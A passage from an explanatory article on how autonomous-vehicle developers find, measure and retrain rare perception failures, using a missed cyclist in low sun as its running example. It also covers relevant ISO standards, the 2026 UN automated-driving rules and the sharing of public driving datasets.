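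The benchmark is easier than real driving data, because the researchers replaced the detectors' output with the correct answer for every error outside the defined groups. The method also needs enough examples, and its results were inconclusive for cars heavily hidden by trees because there were too few of them. If a company's labelled data contains only two cyclists in low sun behind a dusty camera cover, no statistical search will identify them as a group, and the company has to learn about the problem from an incident.

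People can also examine the groups and test their own ideas. In *VISLIX* (2025), experts used an interactive tool to study 13 error groups of a car detector. One noticed snow in some images, searched for more images like them, and concluded that cars covered by snow or branches could be harder to detect.

### Finding more scenes like it

A single near miss provides too little data for training or testing, so the engineers search the fleet's recordings for similar scenes. The obvious way to search is to type in a description. Embacher and colleagues, most of them at Mercedes-Benz, measured how well this works on 423,798 images from 11 driving datasets. People checked every image for 90 rare classes, such as wheelchairs, deer and people on crutches. Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 images with public labels.

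The best model without special training had a mean average precision of 14.27%. A second measure is the share of correct results among the first 100 when 100 images match the search, for example because they contain a wheelchair. The best model averaged 18%. Searching with five example pictures instead of words lowered the best mean average precision to 8.31%. Further training on the researchers' labels raised one model's score for word searches from 9.14% to 12.06%.

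These searches still save a lot of work, since a random ordering would score less than about 0.1% on the rarest classes. But they miss many relevant scenes, and Embacher and colleagues report that the best model sometimes mistook a dirty windscreen for fog.

Automatic tags have similar problems. Yoo and colleagues asked three vision-language models to name the weather in frames from Seeing Through Fog. The best model recognised light fog in 56% of the light-fog frames taken by day and 9% of those taken at night. An engineer who used its tags to find night frames with light fog would miss about nine tenths of them.

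For the cyclist, the engineers can avoid most of the image search. They can calculate the sun's position from the date, time and place, and the car recorded its own direction. In a log of 2 million miles, they find 30,000 miles driven towards a low sun. The offline labels, which draw on lidar and later frames, show 600 cyclists crossing ahead of the car in those miles. People need to look at the images only to check for dust, which they find in 150 of the 600 encounters.

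### Estimating frequency and severity

The model missed the cyclist for a dangerously long time in 45 of the 150 encounters. The engineers simulate each of these without a supervisor, and three end in a collision. In the others, the cyclist clears the path or the model detects her in time. The fault's contribution to the crash rate is its term in the risk sum, f × q, multiplied by the share of failures that end in a collision:

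(150 / 2,000,000 miles) × (45 / 150) × (3 / 45) = 1.5 collisions per million miles

With only three simulated collisions, the 95% range runs from about 0.3 to 4.4 per million miles, but the estimate is still enough to set priorities. Human drivers in Waymo's comparison had 3.77 injury crashes of all kinds per million miles, so the estimated rate would be a large risk from a single fault. The engineers also look at impact speed. If two of the simulated collisions happen at 10 km/h and one at 35 km/h, the faster one deserves much more weight.

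Keeping the three factors separate means that engineers mainly have to remeasure the middle one after retraining the model, because retraining does not change how often cyclists cross in low sun.

### Building the test and retraining

The engineers use 100 of the 150 encounters for training and 50 for testing. They include the encounters that the model handled well, so that the test can measure a failure rate. They put the original near miss in the training set because they have studied it too closely for it to be a fair test.

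Developers must divide the data into training and test sets by encounter, not by frame. Suppose each encounter with a cyclist has 35 nearly identical frames, and a program assigns each frame at random to the training set (80%) or the test set (20%). The chance that all 35 land in the training set is 0.8³⁵, or 0.04%, so almost every cyclist would appear in both sets, and the model could pass the test by memorizing them. Dividing by street and day as well prevents the model from relying on a familiar background.

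Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that targeted retraining helps. They trained a detector further on images with bicycles, giving more weight to those that matched one of their error groups, "bicycle partially occluded by a person". Its average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after further training on the same kind of images without the extra weight. The result covers only one object class and one detector, but it is more encouraging than the attempt to train on ImageNet-A, perhaps because the bicycle failures shared a cause.

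In the example, the old model misses 15 of the 50 test cyclists and the retrained one misses 4. The 95% confidence interval for the new miss rate is 2% to 19%, so retraining has clearly helped, but the remaining risk is uncertain.

Retraining can introduce new faults. A model that has learned to detect faint shapes against the sun may mistake signposts for cyclists and brake for them. The engineers therefore run the new model on all their older tests. If they compare it with the old model on 200 groups of scenes at the usual 5% significance level, about ten groups will look different by chance, so they need new data to check whether any apparent decline is real. The new model can then run in the cars without controlling them until the company trusts it. The engineers have to keep checking it after release, as Waymo's school-bus update showed.

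### How a test loses its value

A test becomes less informative each time engineers use it to choose between models. Suppose they try 20 new versions, each with a true miss rate of 8% and independent errors, on a test with 50 cyclists. There is an 82% chance that at least one version misses at most one cyclist. The engineers would pick that version and report a miss rate of 2% or less, although it is no better than the others. To avoid this, they can compare versions on a separate validation set and then test only the version they choose.

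Embacher and colleagues keep the labels of their test images on a private server, so outside teams cannot train on them. But the images come from published datasets, the oldest from 2012, and a large vision model may have been trained on the same pictures without the labels.

Once the training set includes low sun with dust, results on the 50 test cyclists can still show whether the repair works, but no longer how well the model performs in conditions absent from its training data.

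Wrong labels are harder to notice. An expert using the *VISLIX* tool found apparent errors in which the detector was right: "The model is identifying a car, but the labeler did not." In the low-sun frames, a person working from the picture alone may also overlook the cyclist, and the test would then penalise a model for finding her. Labellers should therefore also have the lidar data and the later frames. Careful labelling is slow; Embacher and colleagues' annotators spent more than a minute on each image, or over 7,000 hours in all.

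### What the safety standards ask for

Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover this work. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise although nothing in the car is broken, for instance because a sensor or an algorithm has limits. It divides the scenarios a car may meet into four groups:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A cyclist on a cloudy day | A cyclist in low sun, after the near miss |
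| Unknown | A cyclist towing a canoe, if the car would cope | A cyclist in low sun, before the near miss |

The standard aims to make both hazardous groups small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. Companies reduce the known hazardous scenarios by improving the system or restricting where and when it operates. They reduce the unknown ones by searching for them through analysis, simulation and driving. In the example, the investigation identifies a previously unknown hazard, and retraining then reduces it.

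Nobody can count unknown scenarios directly. A company has to set its own criteria for acceptable risk and argue that it has met them. The Good-Turing estimate of how often new kinds of event still turn up can support part of that argument.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to machine learning in cars and treats data as part of the safety work. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm consider the existing standards too general and propose ways to turn their aims into numbers. A team would derive data requirements from a safety goal and keep evidence that it has met them. For the cyclist, the goal might be to detect anyone crossing the road from at least 30 metres away. The data requirement might then be 500 crossing cyclists in low sun, a tenth of them filmed through a dusty cover, with a limit on labelling errors.

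Such a requirement lets an auditor check whether the company did what it planned, but not whether the plan was complete. Before the near miss, for example, nobody would have had a particular reason to include dust in the requirement.

### What regulators require

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies them as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, which cover Levels 3 to 5 of driving automation. They do not cover driver assistance, such as the Full Self-Driving software in privately owned Teslas.

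Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, tests in simulation and on tracks and roads, and a safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. Manufacturers must also monitor their cars after release and report on their performance. Minutes of an earlier session of the forum, published by GlobalAutoRegs, describe the drafts as relying more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass or fail criteria.

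A held-out test set showing cyclists in low sun could therefore be part of a safety case, but manufacturers have a lot of freedom to choose their evidence. Bennett Jones notes that the rules also bar a system from relying on learning that modifies it in real time, so a car cannot simply retrain itself after a near miss.

These rules had little legal force in 2026. A UN official expected them to take effect in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) instead gave a date about a month after the vote. Canada still has to put them into its own law. China was drafting more detailed mandatory standards for Levels 3 and 4, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The European Union has had its own approval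 rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, which include an audit of safety management and tests based on traffic scenarios.

### Hundreds of datasets, a few in use

A company without 150 suitable encounters could look for them in public data. Yoo and colleagues counted 647 papers between 2012 and 2026 that introduced new real-world driving data (their appendix also gives 642), from nearly 50 countries. Research concentrates on a few datasets, especially KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, while hundreds of the others have few citations or none.

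To find the papers, the researchers collected more than 26,000 works that cite at least one of five well-known datasets. A language model picked out those that seemed to present new recordings, and people removed the ones that did not. The true number of dataset papers is probably higher, because the search could not find any that cite none of the five, and the manual check did not recover papers that the language model had rejected. Citations are also a rough measure of use, as the researchers acknowledge, since a paper can cite a dataset without using it.

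Small datasets are hard to find, their download links break when students graduate, and each has its own file format and labels. The proposed remedy is a shared platform with searchable descriptions, permanent storage and common formats. One group could contribute recordings and another could label them. Models' failures on existing data would then guide what people record next.

One reasonable objection is that researchers may prefer the famous datasets because they are better, in which case low use is a sensible reason to pass over a dataset. Yoo and colleagues reply that nobody can currently tell a poor dataset from a valuable but specialised one. They have shown that some neglected data exposes failures, but mostly with selected examples. Their case would be stronger if they ran the same models on a random sample of the neglected datasets and counted how often these revealed errors that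 the popular ones did not.

Another objection is that better documentation and common formats would be enough without a new institution. Yoo and colleagues answer that a shared platform would make such standards easier to keep up. That is plausible, but the platform would need permanent funding, compatible licences and some reward for people who maintain data instead of publishing papers, and they don't specify the details.

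Companies might also solve the problem by releasing more data. Nvidia has published recordings from 25 countries. But companies collect data mainly where they expect to do business, so there may still be little data from poorer regions and difficult climates.

Privacy also limits the sharing of driving videos, which can reveal faces, number plates, homes and daily routines. Removing the exact time and place of a recording would protect the cyclist, but outside researchers could no longer calculate where the sun was.

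The most useful failure data stays inside companies. Abbaspour and colleagues report that Tesla's system has taken in over 9 billion miles of supervised driving, and that Waymo's critic has examined more than 100 million autonomous miles. Waymo's public collection of rare scenes contains about 22 hours of driving and doesn't identify which scenes its own cars got wrong. A company that published its failures would help competitors and might give lawyers evidence against it. The UN rules will make safety data available for official oversight, but other developers will learn from it only if companies or regulators publish it.
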